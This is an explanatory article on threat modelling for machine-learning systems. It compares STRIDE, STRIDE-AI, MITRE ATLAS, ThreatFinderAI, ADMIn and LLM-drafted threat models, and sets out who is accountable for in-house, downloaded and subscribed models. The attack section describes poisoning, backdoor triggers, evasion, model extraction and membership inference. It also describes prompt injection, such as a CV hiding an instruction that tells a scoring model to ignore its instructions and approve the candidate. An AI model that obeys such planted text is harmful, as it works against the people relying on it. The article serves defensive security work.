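# Threat modelling for machine-learning systems: models built in-house and models bought as a service

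## What threat modelling is, and what changes when software learns from data

Threat modelling means working out from a system's design who might attack it, what they could do, and how to respond. The resulting threat model is a structured record of these findings, including what the system must protect and which defences counter each attack. Engineers prefer to do this before they build, because a design flaw takes more work to remove once other software depends on it. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, likens threat modelling to measuring twice before cutting.

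Much of the vocabulary of threat modelling comes from Microsoft. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a paper for the company's product teams, distinguishes between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A threat is anything that could happen and harm the system. A vulnerability is the weakness that lets it happen, such as missing encryption, and an attack is the action someone takes to exploit that weakness. The distinction matters for machine learning because a threat can exist even when no engineer can point to a particular mistake.

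### The four questions

Shostack, who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, organised threat modelling around four questions and settled their wording between 2006 and 2014. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes a small piece of ordinary software that can illustrate the questions. In the example, salespeople at a fictional company, Fabrikam, send accounting files from their laptops over the internet to a central server. A program there collects and analyses the files, stores the results in a database and produces weekly reports.

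Modellers usually answer the question "What are we working on?" with a data flow diagram. The diagram shows the system's external parties (people or other systems outside it), processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases) and the flows of data between them. The modeller then adds trust boundaries, which are lines where data or control passes between parties or parts that deserve different degrees of trust. At Fabrikam, the obvious boundary runs between the laptops and the server.

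Hernan and colleagues drew this system twice. The first drawing showed no one reading the analysis database, so the analysis left out a group of people who had access to it. It also showed the salespeople's own software in detail, which implied that files could come only from that software, although an attacker can send the server anything. The second drawing shows everything beyond the boundary only as external parties.

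The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately open, and a team could answer it by brainstorming. Many teams use STRIDE, a checklist that Kohnfelder and Garg introduced, named for the initials of six kinds of threat. Each kind violates a property that a secure system should have. The examples below follow Hernan and colleagues.

| Threat | Property it breaks | At Fabrikam |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Another company's server poses as Fabrikam's and collects the sales files |
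| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes the figures on their way over the internet |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A salesperson overwrites an earlier figure and denies it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A competitor reads the list of salespeople |
| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker makes the server unreachable on the last day of the quarter |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An attacker gets the collection program to run the attacker's own code |

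A process is vulnerable to all six kinds of threat. Data stores and data flows are vulnerable to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and external parties to spoofing and repudiation. The server side of Fabrikam's first drawing has two processes, two stores and three flows, which gives 27 combinations of element and threat to consider. Going through them is tedious, but it means the modeller doesn't have to rely on whatever comes to mind that day.

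STRIDE's categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* gives the example of an attacker who gains extra privileges and then uses them to tamper with data. Deleting a salesperson from Fabrikam's list could count as either tampering or denial of service, and Hernan and colleagues see little point in arguing over which, as long as someone records the threat.

Shostack answers the question "What are we going to do about it?" with four options: mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) gives encryption and access control as the usual mitigations for information disclosure, so Fabrikam would encrypt the files in transit. Elimination can be cheaper. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents which nobody looks at again; a company that stops collecting them no longer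 has to protect them. If its list of salespeople rarely changes, Fabrikam might accept the risk that someone blocks updates to it. Transferring a risk moves the loss to someone else, such as an insurer.

"Did we do a good job?" is the hardest question to answer. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* asks instead whether the job was good enough, which suits a team that is just starting. Shostack keeps the stricter wording because it is hard to say in advance what "enough" would be, and because it encourages teams to look at longer-term results, such as whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer problems over the years. Hernan and colleagues concede that no established measure of a threat model's quality exists, and add that parts which are each secure may not be secure when combined. Microsoft reported that about nine months of threat modelling with customers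 had exposed insecure designs in every engagement. This is good evidence that the method finds problems, but it cannot show how many it misses.

### Software that learns

Threat modelling works best when somebody can describe how each part of the system behaves, and machine learning makes that harder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Machine learning principles*, describes machine learning as a type of artificial intelligence in which computers find patterns in data, or solve problems, without explicit programming. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is often one component among many, as the NCSC points out, and the software around it still faces all its ordinary threats.

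Suppose Fabrikam wants its server to flag suspicious sales. A programmer could write a rule, such as "flag any sale above three times this person's monthly average". Or the company could gather several thousand past sales, label each one honest or fraudulent, and train a model on them. During training, a program makes a prediction for each example, measures the error, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to reduce it. After training, the weights are fixed and determine how the model behaves.

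A learned component passes through several stages: data collection, training, fine-tuning, deployment and use. These are easiest to see in a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Developers first collect text, much of it from the public internet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training data, which is more than any staff could read.

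Training on this mass of text gives the model general abilities. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, to fit the model to a task or to curb unwanted outputs. Deployment makes the model available to people or other programs. The weights normally stay fixed during use, but developers can still give the model new information through its input. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, so the model can use them in its answer without being retrained.

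Three differences from written code follow, and each disturbs a different one of Shostack's questions.

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, so anyone who can change the training examples can change the system without touching its code. The training data and its sources therefore belong in the data flow diagram. Shostack, writing in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), doubted that this requires a new way of looking at trust boundaries; the modeller has to track all of them, including the one that training data crosses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, the NCSC research lead Kate S explains that software security depends on understanding how a component works, so that its owner can test for weaknesses and then fix or accept them. That understanding is hard to get when a model has derived its own logic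 from data, because reading the code reveals less.

A fault in a learned component also often can't be fixed by correcting a line of code. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, contrast this with the usual vulnerability, which comes from a programming mistake and is fixed with a small, local patch. The nearest equivalent for a model is to correct the data and retrain, which can be expensive. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, an early large language model, but decided that it did not justify the estimated $4.6 million for retraining. Retraining may not remove the vulnerability either. In a competition to harden image classifiers against small malicious changes to images, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and such changes still fooled it more than half the time. Those figures are for an older generation of models, but three years later Vassilev and colleagues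 still describe many defences as measures that people adopt because they seem to work, without proof that they are secure.

The last difference is specific to language models, where instructions and data can arrive through the same input channel. A developer writes instructions, adds the user's question and perhaps some retrieved documents, and sends everything to the model as a single text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC article by David C from December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The model may follow this instruction because it only predicts the next token from all the text before it.

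Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. David C accepts the resemblance but considers it dangerous to rely on, because databases have a cure in the parameterised query, which keeps data and commands apart whatever the data contains. Language models have no such cure, and David C suspects that they may never get one. A designer therefore has to limit the damage that a successful injection could cause.

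### The main classes of attack

The definitions here follow the NIST taxonomy, with Fabrikam's fraud model as an occasional illustration.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data or the model itself before the model goes into use, so that it misbehaves either in general or only on inputs the attacker chooses. In one kind of poisoning, called a backdoor, the altered examples pair a trigger, such as a small patch on an image, with a false label. The model learns the pairing and behaves normally until the trigger appears. For example, a Fabrikam salesperson who put a certain product code on enough fraudulent sales labelled "honest" could later use that code to hide false sales. Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and had to take it down in less than 24 hours.

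An evasion attack changes a model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate which small changes to an input will shift the output most, and apply them until the prediction changes. An attacker without the weights can query the model instead, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Researchers have used black and white stickers to make a road-sign classifier misclassify signs. Real attackers may use simpler methods. One group of researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 evasion attempts, in which the attackers had used tricks such as cropping and blurring images.

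In model extraction, the attacker sends queries to a model and uses the answers to learn about its architecture or weights, or to build a copy that performs about as well. The copy may be valuable in itself. It also makes evasion easier, because the attacker can test inputs on it in private, and inputs that fool one model often fool another.

Attackers can use a model to infer things about its training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in that data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so a simple version of the attack guesses "yes" whenever the error falls below a threshold. If the model was trained on records of patients with a rare disease, revealing that someone's record was included is already a breach of privacy. Other attacks recover the data itself. A language model can memorise passages, and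 an attacker who supplies the opening words of one may get the rest, including email addresses and phone numbers.

Prompt injection uses the shared input channel. An attacker places text in the model's input, and the model follows this untrusted text as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that the system will later read, as the job candidate did with the CV. The attacker never interacts with the system directly, and the victim is often the person using it.

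### Three ways to obtain a model

These attacks require different kinds of access. Poisoning requires a way into the training data or the model, whereas extraction can succeed with only the ability to send queries. An attacker's access therefore depends largely on the supply arrangement, meaning how an organisation obtains its model. An organisation that trains in-house gathers the data, runs the training and keeps the weights. A downloaded model has weights that others have trained, but the organisation runs it, and perhaps trains it further, on its own systems. A subscribed model stays on the provider's systems, and the organisation uses it through an interface or inside a software product. Fabrikam could choose any of the three, or train its own fraud model while paying for an assistant that comes with its accounting software.

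Whether an organisation builds a model or buys one as a service, it is likely to depend on parts it did not make. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services among what machine-learning vendors have to source or manage. The software can be recorded in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a standard kind of machine-readable inventory that lists components and how they depend on one another.

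## Methods for finding threats in a system with a learned component

STRIDE lists the kinds of threat to consider for each element of a diagram, but it doesn't cover how to draw a learned component or what "tampering" might look like when the target is a model. Shostack, who co-wrote Microsoft's 2006 article on STRIDE, concedes in Shostack + Friends Blog that analysts who rely on it would probably not discover evasion attacks without special training. Since 2019, companies and researchers have published methods intended to supply the missing knowledge. Some start from the parts of the system that need protecting, and others from lists of known attacks.

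### STRIDE-AI

*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) starts with assets, the things of value that each stage of a model's life uses or produces. The stages run from requirements through data management, training, tuning and deployment to maintenance. The data assets include raw data, labelled data for training, validation data that helps decide when training should stop, test cases for checking the model once it is in use, and the model's outputs. For each asset, the analyst asks how it could fail to do its job, which security property that failure would violate, and which STRIDE threat corresponds to that property.

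The usual definitions of the properties don't fit a model very well, so Mauri and Damiani rewrote them.

| Property | Meaning for a model | STRIDE threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | An output verifiably came from the model | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised parties cannot change or add to the information used or produced during the model's life | Tampering |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Repudiation |
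| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals nothing except its input and output | Information disclosure |
| Availability | The model's outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can send inputs and receive the outputs | Elevation of privilege |

Availability changes the most. A server that answers every request promptly still fails this definition if poisoned training data has made the answers worthless.

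Confidentiality can also be defined more exactly. Let *F* be the model trained on a labelled training set *f*, and let *F′* be a second model trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, the same set with one entry, *e*, replaced by a random entry, *r*. *F* is confidential if someone who watches it work can infer the same information about *e* as they could from watching *F′*. Some models can't meet this standard. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, gives each new item the category of the most similar training example, so it has to store the training set, and anyone who receives the model also receives the data.

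Mauri and Damiani apply the method to a European renewable-energy company that wants to predict equipment failures. Sensors at its power stations send readings to a data-logging card, which signs them. The company's own platform labels the readings and streams the resulting training set to a separate machine-learning platform, which trains the model.

This training set fails if someone deletes enough examples, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels, because any of these can shift the boundary the model learns between categories. Such failures break integrity and authenticity, so the analyst identifies tampering and spoofing as the threats. Spoofing here would mean posing as the company's platform to the learning platform, or the reverse.

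The analyst then works out with the developers what an attacker would need, and draws the answer as a tree with the threat at the top and the conditions for it on the branches. The two main branches for tampering are injecting readings that never came from the company and flipping the labels on the company's own readings. The signatures on the readings rule out injection, so the analyst deletes that branch. They don't protect the labels, because the company adds those after the card has signed the data. Fabrikam would have the same gap if its laptops signed each sales file and someone at head office later marked the sales as honest or fraudulent.

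Mauri and Damiani rank the threats with DREAD, which scores each one from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tampering averages 4.4 and spoofing 4.0, both a medium risk. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that such scores are subjective and can be inconsistent, so a difference of 0.4 means very little.

The step from asset to threat relies on an incomplete lookup table. For labelled data, the table lists only authenticity and integrity. It omits confidentiality, although the formal definition of confidentiality concerns this kind of data, so an analyst who trusted the table would overlook membership inference. It also omits availability, even though the same row describes an attack that adds random examples until any model trained on the data becomes useless. The tree is the more valuable part of the method because it led to a specific weakness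 at a specific point in the system.

### What a catalogue adds

An analyst who uses STRIDE-AI still has to know how attackers break each property, and can learn this from a catalogue of attacks. The best known is ATLAS, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATLAS collects tactics and techniques used against AI systems in real attacks or in demonstrations by security researchers. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary systems.

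*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE framework, shows how to use such a catalogue to choose defences. It divides a system into four elements: its environment (such as networks and storage), the software platform, the model and the data. For each element, it matches threats drawn partly from ATLAS to security controls from the NIST list that US federal agencies already use. It treats the elements separately because the same control often needs different checks for different elements.

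OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has a shorter list for large language models (LLMs), the Top 10 for LLM Applications. Prompt injection comes first. The list also includes problems that need no attacker, such as misinformation, where people rely on a model's false output.

A catalogue makes STRIDE's broad categories concrete. "Tampering with a data flow" becomes "adding a small disturbance to an image so that the model misreads it", which a team can discuss and test. But a catalogue doesn't show whether the threat matters in the team's own system. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review of threats to systems built on language models, matches the STRIDE categories to the OWASP ones and gives each risk a severity score. The risk that an attacker makes the system waste tokens scored higher in one of the review's worked scenarios than in its general list,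 because the attacker in that scenario needed no special privileges. A team that copies severity scores from a catalogue without looking at its own diagram can therefore get its priorities wrong.

### ThreatFinderAI

von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, built a tool, ThreatFinderAI, that connects the diagram to the catalogues. The user begins by naming the asset and the security property that matter most, such as customer data and its confidentiality. The next step is to draw the system in an ordinary diagram editor, with a library of 72 symbols for things like training data, prompts and pre-trained models. The symbols come from a list of AI assets published by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and each one carries a label that software can read.

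The tool extracts the assets from the finished drawing and looks them up in three catalogues: ATLAS, an ENISA report and the OWASP AI Exchange (a broader OWASP collection). The team converted all three into graphs that link each threat to a type of asset and a stage of the life cycle. For example, training data from an untrusted party is linked to poisoning. The user decides which suggested threats apply, looks up countermeasures in the same way, and can then estimate the remaining financial risk.

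The tool can only look up what the user has drawn, so von der Assen and colleagues recommend including the collection of training data in the diagram, even when a provider has trained the model and the user never sees that step. Otherwise, the diagram leaves out part of what an attacker could reach.

To test ThreatFinderAI, four experts built a threat model by hand for a planned platform for storing and analysing clinical data. Two of them specialised in conventional cybersecurity, one in AI security and one in data science, and together they found 44 threats. Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then watched a tutorial and modelled the same platform with the tool. According to the experts, four of the seven, including a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI, identified every relevant threat.

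That is a good result for beginners, but their task was easier than the experts'. The tool's graph held 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts had identified, so participants had to recognise threats rather than think of them themselves. They also had to discard less relevant suggestions, and von der Assen and colleagues don't report how well each participant did this. Usability ratings for the tool ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100 and averaged about 62.

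The second trial involved a law firm that was considering subscribing to a language model to draft objection letters. The firm chose customer data as its key asset and confidentiality as its goal. ThreatFinderAI found ten assets in the diagram and displayed four of them based on that goal. It suggested six threats to customer information, and the user filtered out those that arise during a model's development. The three that remained were leaks through the prompt, sensitive material in the output, and theft from the firm's existing customer database. As countermeasures, the team chose to remove personal details before they reach the model, log inputs and outputs, and have a person review each letter.

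The filtering made the list manageable, but the three threats that remained did not include indirect prompt injection. The team had set aside the firm's case files, which come from a third party, because they were not directly critical to the company. A hidden instruction in one of those files could still cause the model to reveal customer data.

### Lists of attacks and lists of questions

ADMIn (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024) looks for threats from the attacker's point of view. The name stands for attacks on dataset, model and input. It combines a model of how developers build AI software with a classification of attacks from the research literature. The analyst draws the development process, finds where datasets, models and inputs occur in it, and checks the attacks listed for each. Kumar and colleagues applied ADMIn to two real systems.

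Gülen, Tuna and colleagues at the telecommunications company Ericsson expect operators of future 6G mobile networks to offer AI capabilities to customers as a service. Their paper, *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), presents a framework for this narrower setting. The framework sorts assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats and possible countermeasures for each group. It is written more from the provider's point of view than the customer's.

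Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* gives reviewers questions to ask about both products built around machine learning and products that depend on someone else's AI service. It also stresses that conventional security remains essential, because an attacker who gets in through an ordinary weakness can attack the model much more easily. A companion document lists 11 deliberate attacks and 6 kinds of unintentional failure.

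Shostack welcomed this guidance in 2020 but thought it had neglected the diagram. In one of Microsoft's examples, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray so that a normal scan looks abnormal, which according to the guidance takes no special privileges. Shostack sketched a plausible X-ray system and found a condition that the list of attacks had left out. Anyone who has a copy of the image can add noise to it, but putting the altered image back requires permission to write to the hospital's image store.

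Shostack also objected to the emphasis on review questions, which could give the impression that a security adviser does threat modelling just before a product's release. Many of the questions, such as "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how will you know?", are more useful early on, while the team can still change the design. The questions about harm to customers also seemed too narrow. Three of the eight dealt with trolling or bad publicity, a legacy of the Tay chatbot, while the guidance had very little on bias.

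### Three methods applied to one company's system

Most of these methods come with an example chosen by their designers. In July 2026, a team led from Hamburg University of Technology provided a more independent trial in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The team searched the literature for methods suited to generative AI (models that produce text or other content). They kept eight papers from 337 search results and chose three methods from those papers to apply: the AI-as-a-Service framework, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI.

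The test system belongs to a small or medium-sized company. It reads e-mails from customers, including PDF attachments, and produces customised market reports. The data flow diagram has 10 processes, 3 of which use a language model, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external parties. The company subscribes to its models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The researchers concentrated on four processes they classed as AI-aided (one more than in the diagram) and on the data flowing in and out of them.

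Each method's instructions were followed, and the resulting threats were compared with the ten categories on the OWASP list. One category, which concerns databases used for retrieval, did not apply to this system.

| OWASP category | What it means | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Untrusted text overrides the model's instructions | – | Found | Found |
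| Sensitive information disclosure | Output reveals personal or confidential data | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A model or other part from a third party is compromised | – | – | – |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone alters the training data or the model | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the output without checking it | – | – | – |
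| Excessive agency | The model can act with too little human oversight | – | – | – |
| System prompt leakage | The developer's instructions to the model become known | – | – | – |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The database used for retrieval has a flaw | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | People rely on false output | – | – | – |
| Unbounded consumption | Excessive requests use up computing capacity | Found | Found | Found |

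The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine applicable categories, while ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered four each. The framework missed prompt injection, a serious omission for a system that reads e-mails from outside the company. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues credit ThreatFinderAI with the broadest support. It flagged more places in the diagram than ADMIn, but it found the same four categories.

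None of the methods found a supply-chain threat, although the company depends on models that it neither trains nor runs. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues attribute this to the methods' catalogues and symbols, which do not explicitly include third-party components such as machine-learning libraries. They suggest that future tools could read such dependencies from existing records, including software bills of materials, and add them to the diagram.

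Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven criteria, such as whether a method had revealed important threats and how much effort it would take to use regularly. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every one. ADMIn scored lower than the others for finding relevant threats and giving clear advice, perhaps because a third of it deals with attacks on models and this company doesn't develop models. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour, such as trusting a model's output too readily.

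The developers still thought they had learned something. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said of leaks through cloud services that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". They said they would be more likely to adopt a method if it came with templates, a short training session and a connection to their existing task tracker.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that the study covered one system at one company, and that the developers who rated the methods had read a report about them but had not applied them. That report included the comparison with the OWASP list, so the developers knew how each method had scored before they rated it. The coverage figures also depend on the researchers' judgement, because they decided which threats matched which category and left out doubtful matches. The gaps shared by all three methods are the most dependable result, because to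 close them a more generous reader would have to find threats in five categories where the researchers saw none.

### Is ordinary STRIDE enough?

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe traditional methods such as STRIDE as insufficient for generative AI, but their trial can't confirm this because they didn't apply ordinary STRIDE to the company's system. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) share this view in *Threat Modeling for AI* and argue for a method centred on assets. They are concerned that AI is changing from stand-alone applications into agents, which make decisions and operate other software on a user's behalf.

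The *STRIDE-AI* of Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) is a different method from Mauri and Damiani's of the same name. They object that conventional methods assume software responds predictably, whereas a model's behaviour is probabilistic. They redefine each STRIDE category. Tampering becomes poisoning, repudiation becomes the inability to trace an output to its source, and elevation of privilege becomes getting a model to ignore its safety training.

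They tested their approach on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and also read customers' e-mails. They tried 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80 percent of the 150 attempts succeeded. They then stripped formatting code from retrieved documents and put tags around the e-mail text to mark it as data, and the success rate fell to 15 percent. The drop is evidence that the two countermeasures helped, but it is little evidence for the value of the new categories, because an analyst who knew about prompt injection could have recorded it under the old ones.

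Jaal and Bahsi (2025), in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, argue for keeping STRIDE as it is. They modelled a healthcare system that collects readings from patients' sensors and uses a model to support medical decisions. They kept the standard symbols and added the model's whole life cycle to the diagram, with separate processes for preparing data, training, tuning and monitoring performance. Going through these parts element by element, they found 18 threats. Eight were attacks on machine learning, such as poisoning and membership inference, and ten were conventional, such as eavesdropping on patient data.

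The threats Jaal and Bahsi could identify with STRIDE depended largely on which symbol they chose for the model. Some earlier studies had drawn it as an external party, for which STRIDE considers only spoofing and repudiation. An analyst who follows that drawing never considers whether someone could alter or steal the model. Jaal and Bahsi instead drew the place where the organisation keeps its models as a data store, which adds tampering and information disclosure. Tampering can also affect the flow of patient data to the model, and this threat includes evasion attacks.

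Jaal and Bahsi drew a trust boundary where labelled data passes to training, because different teams may handle each side, so the analyst has to examine that flow. They drew none between training and tuning because they assumed that the organisation's own procedures protect the model there. Four experts from their professional networks agreed that the diagram and the threats made sense, although one suggested adding backdoors and another suggested adding insider threats.

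Jaal and Bahsi criticise a later version of Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI for using non-standard diagrams and for leaving the link between the diagrams and the threats unclear. That version also uses a technique from safety engineering that many security staff don't know. Jaal and Bahsi consider ease of use necessary for success because threat modelling brings together people from different backgrounds.

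However, to find their eight machine-learning attacks, Jaal and Bahsi used STRIDE together with two lists of attacks to consider, an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy and Microsoft's guidance. Both sides of the dispute therefore rely on a catalogue, and they disagree about whether a team also needs new categories and new symbols. No one has yet shown that it does, because no one has compared the specialised methods with STRIDE used alongside a complete diagram and a good catalogue.

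The case for ordinary STRIDE is strongest when an organisation trains its own model. Jaal and Bahsi studied only this arrangement and left cloud services and bought-in products to separate studies. A model bought as a service is outside the organisation, so a modeller might reasonably draw it as an external party, and STRIDE would then prompt very few questions about it.

Threat modelling without a catalogue of AI attacks can miss flaws that involve a learned component. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on two applications with deliberate security flaws, which served as an answer key. The larger application, a mock bank with an AI assistant for customers, has 63 flaws, 10 of which involve the assistant. The Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, which generates STRIDE threats from a diagram, covered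 35 of the 63 flaws but none of the 10 that involve the assistant.

The team's own tool, ThreMoLIA, covered 46 of the 63 from the diagram alone, and its best runs found all 10 flaws in the assistant. ThreMoLIA combines STRIDE with ATLAS and the OWASP lists and uses a language model, GPT-5, to write the threats, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the catalogues from that of the language model.

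### Threat models drafted by language models

*ThreMoLIA* (2025) introduced the tool, which is meant to use retrieval-augmented generation. A language model would draft the threats from a database of the project's requirements, design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models, together with the catalogues. When developers add a component, the tool would produce a new version of the threat model for people to review at their next session. Updating it by hand is tedious, so this could be as useful as the first draft. The difficulties include documents of uneven quality and the limited amount of text that a language model can take in at once.

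On the mock bank, ThreMoLIA's coverage rose from 46 flaws to 54 with some project documentation, fell to 52 with more, and reached 58 when the team merged those two sets of results. Adamov and colleagues scored each tool only on the flaws it covered and did not penalise irrelevant threats, which favours tools that list many threats. An expert had to judge whether each threat matched a flaw. The two applications might have been in GPT-5's training data, so the team renamed them.

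Comparisons with human analysts have been less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared the work of novices and experts with 56 threat models that six such tools had produced for two applications with biometric login. The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on the threats that experts had identified. How a tool prompted its language model mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability. The contrast with ThreMoLIA may be partly due to how the tools were tested, since flaws planted in a practice application are likely to be well known.

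Language models are not yet dependable even at sorting threats into categories. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight models, in 52 combinations of model, prompt and settings, on assigning threats against 5G mobile networks to the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling.

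The effect of an unreliable draft depends on who reads it. For *Auspex* (2025), eight experts reviewed threat models that a tool of that name had generated from diagrams. They found the threats clear and mostly agreed that the tool improved the experience of threat modelling. Less experienced readers may have more trouble. In a pilot with 41 participants, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) found that groups with access to a language model accepted more false threats. All participants who received a model's advice took its first answer, and most of them were new to security or had only attended some lectures. The sample was small, and these groups' inexperience may explain part of the result.

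Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, say that a generated threat should identify the flaw in the design and suggest a remedy, explain why the threat matters, and fit the system in question. Much of the output they examined repeated general security advice. When asked for threats to a login system, one tool instead recommended a defence, which was to log every successful and failed attempt.

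## Who controls each part of the system, and what an attacker can reach

A list of threats is only useful if somebody can act on it. When Fabrikam trains its own fraud model, the people who can act work at Fabrikam. When it pays for an assistant inside its accounting software, they may work for the software vendor or for another company that supplies the vendor's model. Knowing whether a model was built or bought doesn't identify these people, because that distinction combines three things that can belong to different parties.

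### Control, visibility and accountability

Control is the power to change a part of the system, and visibility is the ability to inspect it. Accountability is the duty to answer for its failures, whether to customers, a regulator or a court. A company that writes and runs its own software usually has all three.

The table shows who holds each of them under the three supply arrangements. "Developer" means whoever trained a downloaded model, and "provider" means the company that runs a model the organisation subscribes to. Where the entry for accountability is "both", the provider answers to the organisation as far as their contract requires, and the organisation still answers to its own customers and regulators.

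| Part | Trained in-house | Downloaded | Subscribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Organisation holds all three | Control and visibility: developer. Accountability: organisation | Control and visibility: provider. Accountability: both |
| Weights | Organisation holds all three | Control: organisation, over its own copy. Visibility: anyone with a copy. Accountability: organisation | Control and visibility: provider. Accountability: both |
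| Hosting | Organisation holds all three | Organisation holds all three | Control and visibility: provider. Accountability: both |
| Application | Organisation holds all three | Organisation holds all three | Control and visibility: whoever built it. Accountability: organisation if it built the application, otherwise both |
| Connected tools | Organisation holds all three | Organisation holds all three | Control: organisation, within the provider's limits. Visibility and accountability: both |
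| User data | Organisation holds all three | Organisation holds all three | All three: both, once the data reaches the provider |
| User accounts | Organisation holds all three | Organisation holds all three | Control: organisation, through the provider's settings. Visibility: both. Accountability: organisation |

The in-house column describes the simplest case, but an organisation that trains its own model may rent the servers or collect training data from websites that strangers can edit.

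An organisation that downloads a model can inspect its weights and change them by training the model further. However, it may never see the data originally used to train the model, and it can learn little from the weights about why the model behaves as it does.

A subscription also lets the provider see what Fabrikam's employees enter into the assistant, such as a customer's file. Fabrikam still mostly controls who has an account and what data and tools the assistant can use, so it has to put many of its own defences there.

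### How shared-responsibility schemes divide the work

Cloud providers publish shared-responsibility schemes, which set out the security tasks the provider performs and those it leaves to the customer. The division depends on what the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents computers and installs its own software on them. With platform as a service, the customer builds an application on something the provider runs, such as a hosted model. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished product.

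Microsoft has adapted this approach to AI by dividing an application into three layers. The platform layer contains the model, its training data and the machines that run it. It also needs filters to block harmful instructions in the input and harmful content in the output. The application layer takes the user's text, may add context from other data sources, and sends the result to the model. Its defences inspect this added content and any exchanges with connected tools. The usage layer covers the application's users, including their accounts, their devices and the rules they have to follow. Microsoft recommends paying more attention to users' behaviour than with ordinary software, because what they type influences the output so much.

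Whoever does the work in a layer is generally responsible for its security. A company that subscribes to a finished product therefore leaves most of the security of the first two layers to the provider, whereas one that trains and runs its own model is responsible for all three. Some cases fall in between because a provider can offer some of its security controls as settings, such as a filter that the customer can switch on without being able to see how it works.

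Microsoft recommends that companies start with finished products, move to a hosted model if these don't meet a specific need, and build a custom model only if they have deep expertise in data science and security. This is reasonable advice for a company without specialists, although Microsoft sells the products it recommends. A customer who follows it hands over much of the work but also gives up control and visibility.

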